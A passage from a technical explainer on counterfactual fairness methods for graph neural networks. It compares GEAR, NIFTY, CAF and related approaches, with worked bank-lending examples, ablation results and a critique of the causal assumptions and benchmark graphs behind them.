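With the sum read correctly, a discriminator that gives the right range a probability of 0.9 adds −1.1 to the loss after weighting, and one that gives every range 0.25 adds −13.9. The encoder can therefore lower the loss a lot by removing information about s. It can lower the loss even more by making the discriminator give the right range a very low probability, since a probability of 0.01 adds −46. Training can therefore fall into the same circular pattern as FairGNN's, and GEAR has no covariance penalty to steady it. The ranges are also coarse. 20-node subgraphs with 10 and 14 members of group 1 fall in the same range, so H can reveal that difference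 without penalty.

Both FairGNN and GEAR therefore use adversarial training, for different purposes:

| | FairGNN | GEAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary reads | The classifier's node representations | The autoencoder's latent vectors |
| What it predicts | A node's own s | The range of the average s in a subgraph |
| When it trains | Together with the classifier | Before the classifier |
| What it is for | Predictions that do not reveal s | Latent vectors from which to decode counterfactuals |

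GEAR trains each client's representation to match those of the client's own counterfactuals. Because it uses no adversary, nothing in training pushes the two groups towards the same distribution of representations, so a client's representation may still differ from those of people in the other group.

A bank with a causal model it trusts can skip the autoencoder. Ma and colleagues note that the causal model can generate the counterfactuals directly, with no change to the rest of GEAR.

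### Generating the counterfactual subgraphs

GEAR changes each subgraph in two ways. Self-perturbation flips the central node's s. Neighbour-perturbation keeps the central node's s and draws random values of s for all the other nodes. In both cases, the decoder generates a complete new subgraph from the new values and the old latent vectors.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned that savings, in thousands, equal a background amount plus 2 for members of group 1, and that the latent vectors store the background amounts. These are 4 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C, 5 for D and 3 for E. Each cell gives s, then savings:

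| Client | Original | A flipped | Neighbours, draw 1 | Neighbours, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 | 0, 4 | 1, 6 | 1, 6 |
| B | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 |
| C | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 6 |
| D | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 0, 5 |
| E | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

The decoder can also change edges. If clients in the same group are more likely to deal with each other, it may remove the edge between A and B after A's flip, because the two no longer share a group.

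A subgraph of 20 nodes has 19 neighbours, whose sensitive attributes can be set in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways. GEAR draws C = 2 of these settings per node. If all settings are equally likely, only about 2% of draws put 15 or more of the 19 neighbours in the same group. On a graph like Pokec-z, where 95% of friendships stay within a region, such one-sided neighbourhoods are normal, so most draws don't resemble real neighbourhoods.

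Such subgraphs are useful only if their decoded features and edges are close to what would really have happened. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes GEAR's counterfactuals as still unrealistic.

### Training the encoder and the classifier

The autoencoder has now done its work, and GEAR trains a separate GNN, the subgraph encoder, on the original and generated subgraphs. This is a Siamese network, meaning that the same encoder, with the same weights, processes every version of the input. It produces three representations of the central node i:

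- z_i from the original subgraph
- z̄_i from the subgraph with i's own s flipped
- z̲_i from the subgraphs with changed neighbours, averaged over the C draws

The fairness loss pulls the representations together:

L_f = (1/|V|) Σ_i [(1 − λ_s) d(z_i, z̄_i) + λ_s d(z_i, z̲_i)]

V is the set of nodes, and d is a distance such as the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The weight λ_s = 0.4 divides the loss between the two kinds of change. A classifier f turns z_i into a prediction, which gives the prediction loss L_p, usually the cross-entropy. The total is

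L = L_p + λ L_f + μ‖θ‖²

with λ = 0.6 and μ = 10⁻⁵. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights θ and discourages large ones. Ma and colleagues write L_p as an average over all n nodes, but it can only use the nodes with known labels.

Suppose the encoder gives client A these representations:

| Subgraph | Representation of A | Cosine distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | |
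| A flipped | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 |
| Neighbours, draw 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 |
| Neighbours, draw 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Average of the two draws | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.29 |

A's contribution to the fairness loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.14. If A repaid an earlier loan and the classifier's score is 0.8, the prediction loss is 0.22. The total loss is then 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.31, plus a small penalty on the weights. Most of the fairness loss comes from the neighbours, so training will mainly make A's representation less sensitive to their groups.

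An encoder that gave every client the same representation would make L_f zero. The prediction loss prevents this, because the classifier would then have to make the same prediction for every client.

Averaging the draws before measuring the distance can hide how far each draw is from the original. If draw 2 had given (0.8, −0.6), each draw would be 0.20 from the original, but their average, (0.8, 0), would point the same way as the original, so the distance would be zero. A classifier that relied on the second number could then approve A in one draw and refuse A in the other without increasing the fairness loss. Measuring each draw's distance and then averaging the distances avoids this problem and needs no extra encoding.

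The cosine distance also ignores vector length. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a distance of zero, but a final layer that approves when the first number exceeds 2 would approve only the second. A bank should therefore track the number of changed decisions as well as L_f.

The settings in the experiments were:

| Setting | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in each subgraph | k | 20 |
| Ranges for the average s | B | 4 |
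| Weight of the discriminator term | β | 10 |
| Draws of the neighbours' s | C | 2 |
| Share of the fairness loss for neighbours | λ_s | 0.4 |
| Weight of the fairness loss | λ | 0.6 |
| Weight of the penalty on large weights | μ | 10⁻⁵ |

Ma and colleagues used representations of 1,024 numbers, batches of 100 nodes, 1,000 epochs and a learning rate of 0.001. They trained on 60% of the nodes, a far larger labelled share than in Dai and Wang's experiments on Pokec, and used 20% each for validation and testing.

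### How NIFTY differs

GEAR's main predecessor is NIFTY, which Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, designed to make representations both fair and stable, meaning that small random changes to the input should hardly affect them. It has no autoencoder and no causal model. To create an altered copy of the graph, it makes three changes:

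1. It flips s.
2. It adds random noise to each of the other features with probability 0.1.
3. It deletes each edge with probability 0.001.

NIFTY leaves everything else unchanged. In the bank example, flipping A's s would leave A's savings at 6, while GEAR's decoder would lower them to 4. NIFTY therefore targets the narrow definition of counterfactual fairness.

Its training loss also compares representations of the original and the copy:

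L_s = average over nodes of ½ [D(t(z), sg(z̃)) + D(t(z̃), sg(z))]

Here z and z̃ are a node's representations in the two graphs, D is the cosine distance and t is a small extra network trained to match one representation to the other. Training treats a representation marked sg (stop-gradient) as a constant, so each half of the loss adjusts only one side. NIFTY's total loss is (1 − λ) L_c + λ L_s, where L_c is the classification loss and λ = 0.6. GEAR also uses λ = 0.6, but its fairness loss has 0.6 times the weight of its prediction loss, while NIFTY's has 1.5 times.

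NIFTY's counterfactual also differs from GEAR's. Agarwal and colleagues define it by flipping one node's s, but Ma and colleagues describe NIFTY as flipping every node's s in a single copy of the graph, and point out that the neighbours' influences may then cancel out. In the chain, A deals with B in group 1 and C in group 0. Flipping everyone's s puts B in group 0 and C in group 1, so the average s of A's contacts is still one half. A model that used this average to decide on A's loan would give the same answer in both graphs. GEAR's random draws would usually change the average and reveal that the model depends on it.

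NIFTY also changes the GNN itself. In each layer, it divides the weight matrix that acts on a node's own representation by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this limits, but does not eliminate, the change in a node's representation when its s is flipped. Their proof drops the neighbours' contribution because training deletes very few edges. But if the copy flips every node's s at once, the neighbours' features change too, and their contribution may not be small.

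On the Bail graph, Agarwal and colleagues tested each part separately with a GCN, averaging over five runs. The third column gives the share of predicted labels that change when a node's own s flips, a narrower test than δ_CF:

| Version | AUC (%) | Labels that flip (%) | Δ_SP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 86.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Weight normalisation only | 80.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
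| Both (NIFTY) | 81.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The similarity loss accounted for most of the reduction in flipped decisions and lowered AUC by less than two points. Weight normalisation on its own lowered AUC by more than six. A bank that uses NIFTY could reasonably start without the normalisation and add it only if too many decisions still flip. It could also start with a smaller λ. On a graph of 1,000 German bank clients, with a different GNN, λ = 0.1 cut the share of flipped labels by 94%.

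### What each part of GEAR contributes

Ma and colleagues removed one part of GEAR at a time. The version without the autoencoder simply flips the sensitive attributes and leaves the features and edges alone, much as NIFTY does, but on subgraphs. The version with no perturbation trains on the original subgraphs only. Averages over ten runs were:

| Version | δ_CF (%), synthetic | δ_CF (%), Bail | δ_CF (%), Credit | Δ_SP (points), synthetic | Δ_SP (points), Bail | Δ_SP (points), Credit |
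|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GEAR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| No autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| No self-perturbation | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| No neighbour-perturbation | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| No perturbation | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 12.2 |

Every removal raised δ_CF. Removing the neighbour-perturbation raised it more than removing the self-perturbation on all three graphs, which fits the counterfactual test behind δ_CF, since that test changes many neighbours for each node. On Credit, however, these two versions had standard deviations of 2.7 and 4.7 points, larger than their averages, so their order there is weak evidence.

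The autoencoder reduces δ_CF less than simple flips do. On Bail, simple flips lowered δ_CF from 2.7% without perturbation to 0.7%, and adding the autoencoder lowered it to 0.3%. Credit shows the same pattern. The autoencoder accounted for 0.4 of the 1.0 points gained on the synthetic graph, where its benefit should be easiest to see because the features respond to s and the test uses the true counterfactuals. A bank could therefore train the version with simple flips first, and pretrain an autoencoder only if the remaining δ_CF is too high.

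On the synthetic graph, most of the improvement came from neither kind of perturbation. δ_CF was 10.1% for a plain GCN, 1.2% for GEAR without counterfactuals (and therefore without the fairness loss), and 0.2% for full GEAR. Working on small subgraphs may explain the first drop, but every ablated version uses subgraphs, so the ablations don't isolate their effect. Removing only the subgraphs would test this.

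Any loss of accuracy from the counterfactual training was too small to measure reliably. Full GEAR was 1.1 points less accurate than the version without perturbation on the synthetic graph, 0.8 points less accurate on Bail and 0.2 points more accurate on Credit. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 points.

Ma and colleagues also varied the settings on Bail. Raising λ or λ_s made the predictions fairer and slightly less accurate. Larger subgraphs also made them fairer, but the gain became small beyond 20 nodes. More draws of the neighbours' attributes helped too, as expected, since two draws cover few of the possible settings. All five types of GNN they tried as the subgraph encoder performed well, and GraphSAGE performed best.

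### What GEAR costs to run

GEAR computes the PageRank scores and pretrains the autoencoder before the main training, although pretraining includes an adversary and may need several attempts. For each client in a main training step, GEAR then encodes the original subgraph, one self-perturbed subgraph and two neighbour-perturbed ones. With 20 nodes in each subgraph, this takes 80 node updates per layer, compared with one for an ordinary GCN. On Credit, one pass over all 30,000 clients takes 2.4 million node updates per layer. Each additional perturbed subgraph adds another 20 per client.

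Memory is less of a problem. A batch of 100 clients involves 8,000 node updates per layer regardless of the graph's size, while a GCN trained on the whole graph must hold all of it in memory. NIFTY encodes the whole graph and its altered copy, which takes much less computation than GEAR's 80 updates per person. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) write in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* that flipping attributes across the whole graph reduces computation but fails to model how s affects the rest of the data.

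A bank can use *PyGDebias*, an open-source library by Dong, Lei and colleagues, instead of writing this code itself. The library includes GEAR, NIFTY and FairGNN. Calling `fit` trains a model, and calling `predict` evaluates it. Jing Ma, GEAR's first author, is on the PyGDebias team.

The requirement to know s for every node may be the hardest to meet. GEAR uses s in the discriminator's target, the decoder's input and the classifier's input features. The bank would need the attribute of every client in the network, including those who never apply for a loan. It could fill in missing values with an estimator like FairGNN's, but this is risky. If the estimator puts a client in the wrong group, flipping the estimate moves the client back to their true group, and GEAR treats a description of the real person as the counterfactual.

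The trained classifier also needs s. To decide on A's loan, it uses A's group and the groups of up to 19 other people, which a lender may have no right to use or even ask for. Leaving s out of the classifier's input might solve this, since the decoded savings and edges would still change with s. But Ma and colleagues did not test this version in their ablations, and a counterfactually fair predictor sometimes needs s, as in the earlier example of the insurer and the red cars.

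## How far GEAR's counterfactuals can be trusted

GEAR trains its classifier to ignore the difference between a client and that client's counterfactual versions. If the autoencoder generates the wrong versions, the classifier learns to ignore the wrong changes. Suppose client A has savings of 6 thousand and would have had 3 thousand in the other group, but the autoencoder generates 5 thousand. The classifier then learns to treat 5 thousand like 6 thousand, but it could still approve A at 6 thousand and refuse A at 3 thousand.

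### What GEAR assumes

Ma and colleagues assume that nothing in their causal model causes the sensitive attribute s, while s can affect the other features, the edges and the labels. This assumption is more plausible for race and age than for region. A client's savings cannot change their age, but people move for work, so on the Pokec graphs the label (field of work) may partly cause s (region). If so, an autoencoder trained on those graphs would model an effect of work on region as an effect of region.

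Even race can become related to a person's background if the data cover only selected people. The Bail graph contains only defendants whom courts released. Suppose that charge severity runs from 1 to 10, that every level is equally common in both groups, and that race has no effect on it. If courts release members of group 0 up to severity 8 and members of group 1 only up to severity 4, the average severity among released defendants is 4.5 in group 0 and 2.5 in group 1. A model fitted to these data would predict that moving someone from group 0 to group 1 lowers the severity of their charge by 2. But a group 0 defendant with severity 6 would still have had severity 6 in group 1, and would not have been released, so they would not be in the data.

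GEAR's adversarial step makes this worse. It removes information about s from the latent vectors, on the assumption that background is unrelated to s. Among released defendants, severity is related to s, so the encoder discards part of the information about severity, and the decoder adds that part back as an effect of race. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that counterfactuals from a model of selected data are hard to interpret causally in such cases. One could interpret them as describing people who would have entered the data whatever their group, but nobody can identify those people.

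GEAR also assumes that a node depends little on anything outside its context subgraph, so it treats 20 nodes as enough. Ma and colleagues' experiments hardly test this assumption. People in their synthetic graph have about four neighbours on average, so most neighbourhoods fit into the subgraph. Each person's features respond only to their own sensitive attribute, both in that graph and in the model used to evaluate Bail and Credit. Real effects can extend further. For example, a client's savings may depend on an employer whose income depends on customers the client has never met.

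The autoencoder's discriminator raises a different problem. It tries to predict the average s of a subgraph, and GEAR assumes that latent vectors which defeat it are free of the influence of s. But hiding the average does not hide each person's own group. Take a subgraph of two clients, A and B, whose groups are independent coin tosses, and suppose the latent vectors store a single bit:

| A's s | B's s | Average s | Stored bit |
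|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 at random |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 at random |

The bit equals 1 half the time whatever the average is, so no discriminator can use it to predict the average. But A is in group 1 in 75% of the cases where the bit is 1. The decoder could use the bit to partly recover A's group, and flipping A's s would then change A's savings too little. Training may never produce this pattern, but a second discriminator that predicts each client's own s would detect it with little extra computation.

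### Two causal models that fit the same data

Suppose all these assumptions hold. The data still do not determine what a client's neighbourhood would have looked like with another s. Imagine that 60% of pairs of clients in the same group deal with each other, and 20% of pairs in different groups do. Here are two explanations:

- Model 1: every pair has some underlying reason to deal, strong or weak, and a pair from different groups needs a stronger one. Any pair that would deal across groups would also deal within a group.
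- Model 2: some clients prefer to keep their finances private from their own community. The pairs that would deal across groups are ones that would not deal within a group.

Now take 100 pairs in the same group, 60 of which deal, and ask what would have happened if one client in each pair had belonged to the other group:

| | The 60 pairs that deal | The 40 pairs that don't | Pairs dealing afterwards |
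|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 continue, 40 stop | None start | 20 |
| Model 2 | All 60 stop | 20 start | 20 |

Both models give rates of 60% and 20%, so data on who deals with whom can't show which is right. Even an experiment that assigned clients to groups at random would produce the same two rates. But the models differ on what would happen to individuals. Suppose A does not deal with C, a wealthy client in the same group, and the bank would approve A only with a contact like C. Under Model 1, the bank would have refused A whichever group C belonged to. Under Model 2, there is a 50% chance that A would have dealt with C, and got the loan, if C had been in the other group. Whether the classifier is fair to A in this respect therefore depends on which model is right.

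*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that the measures behind counterfactual fairness cannot be computed from observational data, even if the causal diagram is known and there are no hidden common causes. Researchers accept this difficulty because, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains, any substantial claim about fairness to an individual, rather than to a group on average, depends on comparing that person's outcomes as a member of each group.

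An extra assumption can determine the counterfactuals for some variables. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) relies on bijective generation, which means that background values and outcomes match one to one once the causes are fixed. For a single number such as savings, if a higher background value always means higher savings, people keep their rank when their group changes. Edges cannot satisfy this assumption in the example. An edge is either present or absent, so the background would have only two values, and a change of group could only leave every pair as it was or reverse every pair. The 60% rate would therefore stay at 60% or become 40%, and could not fall to 20%.

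A more cautious option is to report a range. In the example, between 0 and 20 of the 60 existing edges would survive the change, so the share that survives lies between zero and one third. This is called partial identification, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to counterfactual fairness, with a recidivism score as an example.

GEAR's autoencoder gives a single estimate of each counterfactual, without a range. The estimate depends on the autoencoder's architecture, prior and training run. Knowing the correct causal diagram would not fully solve this. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that a generator built on the diagram still has to estimate each person's background variables, and that errors in these estimates mean its counterfactuals are not guaranteed to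 be faithful.

The bank can still catch some bad decoders by moving every client to group 1. If s has no causes and the data are not selected, the resulting savings should be distributed like those of the real clients in group 1, and edges should appear at the rate found among pairs in the same group. A decoder that fails this check is wrong, but one that passes could still follow either Model 1 or Model 2. This is a reason to take the advice Silva quotes from the original 2017 paper and treat any such model as provisional.

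### What a low flip rate shows

Ma and colleagues compute the flip rate δ_CF from their own causal model on the synthetic graph, and from a simple fitted model on Bail and Credit. In the synthetic model, each of the 2,000 nodes has s = 1 with probability 0.4 and a background of 50 random numbers. Its features are 25 of those numbers, plus a fixed vector if s = 1. The label depends on the background and on the average s of the node and its neighbours. Two nodes i and j are linked with probability

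σ(cos(Z_i, Z_j) + 0.01 × [s_i = s_j])

where Z is the background, cos is the cosine similarity and the bracket is 1 if both nodes have the same s and 0 otherwise. Changing s and recomputing everything from the same background gives the exact counterfactual.

This formula cannot have produced the graph by itself. The cosine similarity of two random 50-number vectors is usually close to 0, so most edge probabilities would be close to 0.5, and the formula would create about 1 million edges among the 2 million pairs of nodes. Ma and colleagues report 4,120. They may have kept only the most similar pairs, since doing so would make about 58% of the edges intra-group, which is close to the reported 57.7%. Anyone who reproduces the test has to guess how they selected the edges.

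The model for Bail and Credit changes a person's features by the difference between the group means:

counterfactual x = x + mean of the other group − mean of the person's own group

It then redraws the edges with σ(cos(x_i, x_j) + γ × [s_i = s_j]), where x is the counterfactual features without s, and fits only γ to the data. In the earlier severity example, the rule that produces the counterfactual features would change a 6 to a 4 and a 1 to −1, which is impossible.

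The edge rule has the same problem as the synthetic one. A cosine is never below −1, so the rule would link any two people in different groups with a probability of at least σ(−1), or 27%. On Bail, the average defendant would have at least 2,500 neighbours of the other race, compared with about 16 in the real graph. No value of γ can change this, because γ affects only pairs in the same group. The published scores must therefore depend on some further step that limits the number of edges. Ma and colleagues say they also tried other causal models, with generally consistent results, but they show only this one.

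GEAR's scores are still informative. The evaluation model is separate from the autoencoder, so GEAR did not train on the counterfactuals used to test it. On Bail, 0.3% of GEAR's predicted labels flipped under these counterfactuals, compared with 13.2% for an ordinary GCN. On Credit, the rates were 0.1% and 4.2%. GEAR's predictions barely change when features shift by the group difference and edges change with them, unlike the GCN's.

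GEAR's low flip rates are weak evidence that its autoencoder produces correct counterfactuals, because methods without an autoencoder also have low ones. NIFTY, when built on GraphSAGE, had flip rates of 1.3% on Bail and 0.4% on Credit. In the ablations, GEAR's flip rate stayed low when simple flips replaced the autoencoder. A model can also have a low flip rate because it uses few features that differ between groups, whatever counterfactuals it trained on.

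A low score also does not rule out unfairness under a different causal model. Moving features by the difference in means assumes that people keep their exact distance from their group's average. The bank in the earlier example scores clients by how far their savings are above or below their own group's mean. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, none of its decisions would flip. Many would flip if a person's savings in one group were unrelated to what they would have been in the other. The synthetic graph cannot reveal this problem, because its features also move by a fixed amount when s changes.

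### Searching for real people instead

Guo and colleagues object to GEAR's generated counterfactuals as well as to NIFTY's simple flips of the sensitive attribute. GEAR's autoencoder is trained without any real counterfactuals, so nothing corrects its mistakes. Their alternative, CAF, looks for counterfactuals among the people already in the graph. For a woman with a low credit score, it would look for a man with a similar background and the same score.

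CAF rests on a causal model of its own. Each person has content features, which determine the label, and environment features, which s determines. Together they produce the person's observed features and connections. A GNN therefore computes a representation in two halves, c for content and e for environment, and the classifier reads only c. Training works as follows:

1. Pretrain the GNN on the known labels, and use its predictions as labels for everyone else.
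2. For each person, find the 10 nearest people with the same label and a different s, measured by the distance between their full representations.
3. Find the 10 nearest people with the same s and a different label.
4. Pull the person's c towards the c of the people from step 2, and their e towards the e of the people from step 3. Also push c and e to be at right angles, so that they store different information.
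5. Repeat the search every 10 epochs.

Another loss trains c and e together to predict the graph's edges, so that the representation keeps information about the network. As printed, this loss has log p where it should have log(1 − p) for pairs without an edge, so it rewards predicting an edge between every pair.

To test the quality of the counterfactuals, Guo and colleagues generated a graph of 2,000 nodes from CAF's causal model and measured the distance between the representations of each method's counterfactuals and those of the true ones, averaged over all nodes. CAF came closest, ahead of NIFTY and GEAR. This supports the complaint about generated counterfactuals, but the test favours CAF because s has no effect on the label or the content features in the synthetic data, as CAF assumes and contrary to what GEAR assumes. The distances also depend on the scale of each method's vectors,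 so the comparison is fair only if all three methods use the same scale.

Even on this graph, CAF was not close to counterfactual fairness. When Guo and colleagues flipped everyone's s, 7.1% of CAF's predicted labels changed, compared with 11.8% for plain GraphSAGE. Removing the loss that pulls matched people together raised the rate to 10.4%, so the matches did help. Searching for matches only among people with known labels gave 9.7%. Skipping the pretraining gave 13.5%, worse than plain GraphSAGE, so the search evidently needs a good representation to start from.

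### What searching assumes in turn

A real person is realistic, but may still be the wrong counterfactual. In the earlier example, savings equal a background amount plus 2 for members of group 1:

| Person | s | Background | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| A with a different s | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The nearest real client in group 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A search for someone who resembles A finds a person with the same savings and a better background. Matching A's representation to this person's trains the classifier to treat savings of 6 the same in both groups, as a model that ignores s would. A counterfactually fair model would instead treat A's 6 like a 4 in group 0. CAF can avoid this mistake only if the representation already separates A's background from the effect of s, but the search is supposed to produce that separation.

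The requirement of equal labels adds another assumption. In CAF's causal model, s and the label are independent, so both groups should have the same share of positive labels. Data from a bank whose groups repay at different rates would violate this assumption. If the labels reflect unequal treatment, matching on them also preserves that inequality. For example, if the labels record arrests, an innocent person arrested in a heavily policed neighbourhood would be paired with an offender elsewhere. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) address this in *Toward fair graph neural networks via real counterfactual samples* with RFCGNN+, which also searches for real counterfactuals but corrects for biased labels and modifies message passing. They report that it works on four real graphs and one synthetic graph.

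Finally, on a segregated graph, a client whose contacts all belong to group 1 may have no close match in group 0. CAF takes the 10 nearest people however far away they are, so clients like this get the worst matches. Message passing also makes s easiest to detect for these clients. A bank could record the distance to each match and compare it with the usual distance between people in the same group.

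### From search to rewiring and generation

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* uses the search to change the graph. Its method, Fair-ICD, keeps every edge between groups. Where an edge joins two people in the same group, it replaces the neighbour with a similar person from the other group, if the search finds one. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of friends from the other region from 0.73 to 8.13, and cut the number of users with no such friend from 46,134 to 8,183. To cover people without good matches, a small network learns to predict the average features of these new neighbours from a person's own features. Fair-ICD adds this prediction to the person's features, trains a GNN on the original edges, and uses an adversary to make s hard to predict from the result.

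A search that uses s is impossible when s is unknown. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposes Fairwos for this case. Fairwos trains an encoder to predict the labels and treats each number in the resulting vector as a pseudo-sensitive attribute, assuming that any influence of s must pass through these numbers. For each pseudo-attribute, it finds similar people with the same label but a different value of that attribute, and trains the model to bring their representations closer together.

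Fairwos's design has two weaknesses. First, its attribute values are continuous, so almost any two people have different values, and requiring them to differ hardly restricts the search unless the code first groups the values. Second, Fairwos is meant to give more weight to attributes that influence the representation more, but its formula gives them less. For example, with a regularisation weight of 1, two attributes with distances of 0.2 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

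FairGDiff goes back to generating graphs, this time with a diffusion model, which learns to create data by adding noise to real examples and training a network to remove it. In *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask whether each edge would exist if two people in the same group had been in different groups, or the reverse. They find the most similar pair with the opposite relationship and predict the edge from the pair's other features. The diffusion model trains on the original and counterfactual graphs together, and an ordinary GCN then trains on the graph it generates. FairGDiff keeps all other features fixed, which Wang, Du and colleagues count as an advantage, but Ma and colleagues developed GEAR because of this simplification.

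These are the results for GCNs, with accuracy in percent and Δ_SP in percentage points:

| Method | Graph | s | Accuracy, plain GCN | Accuracy, method | Δ_SP, plain GCN | Δ_SP, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-ICD | Pokec-n | Region | 68.6 | 69.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Fairwos | Pokec-n | Region | 68.9 | 70.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Fairwos | Pokec-z | Region | 69.7 | 70.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| FairGDiff | Pokec-n | Gender | 67.1 | 65.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
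| FairGDiff | Pokec-z | Gender | 67.8 | 66.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

All three methods narrowed the parity gap, although Fairwos's improvement on Pokec-n is much smaller than the variation between its runs. Much of FairGDiff's improvement came from diffusion itself, since a GCN trained on the output of a plain diffusion model already had a Δ_SP of 2.5 on Pokec-z. More importantly, none of the three papers measures how many predictions flip when s changes. The methods use counterfactuals to reach parity, so these results give little evidence about whether any individual's decision depended on s.

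### Admitting that the causal model is uncertain

Valério and colleagues measure how much a fairness audit depends on the assumed causal diagram, without changing the classifier. Their method, CF-GU, resamples the data many times and runs a causal discovery algorithm on each sample to propose diagrams that fit the data. The user can rule out some diagrams, for instance by declaring that s has no causes. CF-GU fits equations to each remaining diagram, generates counterfactuals from each, and reports the range of flip rates.

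In a test with two features and a known data-generating process, the conclusion about one logistic regression depended almost entirely on the restrictions. The figures are the share of its negative predictions that became positive when s changed from 0 to 1:

| Restriction on the diagrams | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| s has no causes | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
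| s does not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

An auditor who wrongly ruled out an effect on the first feature would have been confident that the classifier was fair. On COMPAS, a set of court records from Florida, the weak assumption that no variable in the data causes race, age or sex was enough for a clear result. Under that assumption, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants whom a classifier rated unlikely to reoffend would have been rated likely to reoffend if they had been Black, depending on the classifier. None of the three classifiers received race as an input.

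CF-GU fits linear equations and assumes no hidden common causes, so its intervals don't account for disagreements between models that share a diagram, such as the two explanations of who deals with whom. Its discovery algorithm also assumes that people in the data are independent of one another, which is false for clients in a payment network.

*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Stumpf and Quinzan, 2026) does not require a causal diagram. Its GNN works on graphs whose nodes are variables, such as race and income, rather than people. It learns to answer counterfactual questions directly from data by training on examples whose true counterfactuals are known. When the training examples came from the same causal model as the test, its squared error was 1.6 to 7 times lower than that of methods given the true diagram and the same examples. A model trained on 10 variables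 also worked well with up to 30. But true counterfactuals are available only in simulations, so a bank would have to write a simulator of its clients, which would again depend on untestable assumptions.

The most practical option for a bank that wants to use GEAR may be to train against more than one causal model. Valério and colleagues describe earlier work by Russell and others that makes a classifier approximately fair under several hand-written models at once. GEAR's fairness loss accepts counterfactuals from any source, so the bank could average it over those generated by the autoencoder, by a shift in group means and by a model of its own in which edges respond differently. It could also report δ_CF separately for each. A large difference between the scores would mean that the fairness result depends on a causal assumption the bank has to defend.

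## Setting up a comparison that can tell the methods apart

One way to compare FairGNN with GEAR is to train both on a public graph and measure their accuracy and Δ_SP. Besides the method, published results on the usual graphs depend on which version of the graph the researchers loaded, which training epoch they reported and whether the model had learned to tell people apart at all. A bank can check each of these before it trusts someone else's comparison or runs its own.

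### The usual graphs

Six graphs appear in most studies. Qian and colleagues count their nodes and edges as follows:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | s | Label | An edge joins two people who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | Field of work | Are friends on a Slovak social network |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | Field of work | Are friends on the same network |
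| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | Nationality | Salary above the median | Are linked on Twitter |
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk | Have similar credit accounts |
| Bail | 18,876 | 311,870 | Race | Bail or no bail | Have similar criminal records and demographics |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Age, under 25 or older | Default or no default | Have similar spending and payments |

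The edges in the Pokec and NBA graphs record real relationships. German, Bail and Credit began as ordinary tables. The NIFTY paper turned them into graphs by joining each pair of people whose similarity reached a set share of the highest similarity in the table (80% for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit), so two defendants joined in the Bail graph may never have met. The bank's payment network is more like Pokec, because a payment between two clients is information that their individual records don't contain.

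### One name, several graphs

The Credit graph has a different number of edges in almost every paper. Ma and colleagues list 137,377, Dong and colleagues' benchmark lists 200,526, and Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) lists 304,754, and *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,873,716.

Some of these edge counts describe the same graph, counted differently. Sasaki's figure is exactly 2 × 137,377 + 30,000, because it counts every edge in both directions and adds a link from each of the 30,000 people to themselves for the GCN's averaging. Ye and colleagues' figure is likewise 2 × 1,421,858 + 30,000. That leaves three different graphs, since 200,526 matches neither of the other two, however the edges are counted.

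The difference is large enough to change the results. The average person has about 9 neighbours in Ma and colleagues' version, few enough to fit in GEAR's 20-node subgraph, and 95 in Qian and colleagues', of whom the subgraph can hold only a fifth. The larger version is also much more segregated, with 96% of its edges joining people in the same age group. The smaller version has 88%, which is not far above random mixing. FairGNN's estimator of s should therefore work better on the larger graph.

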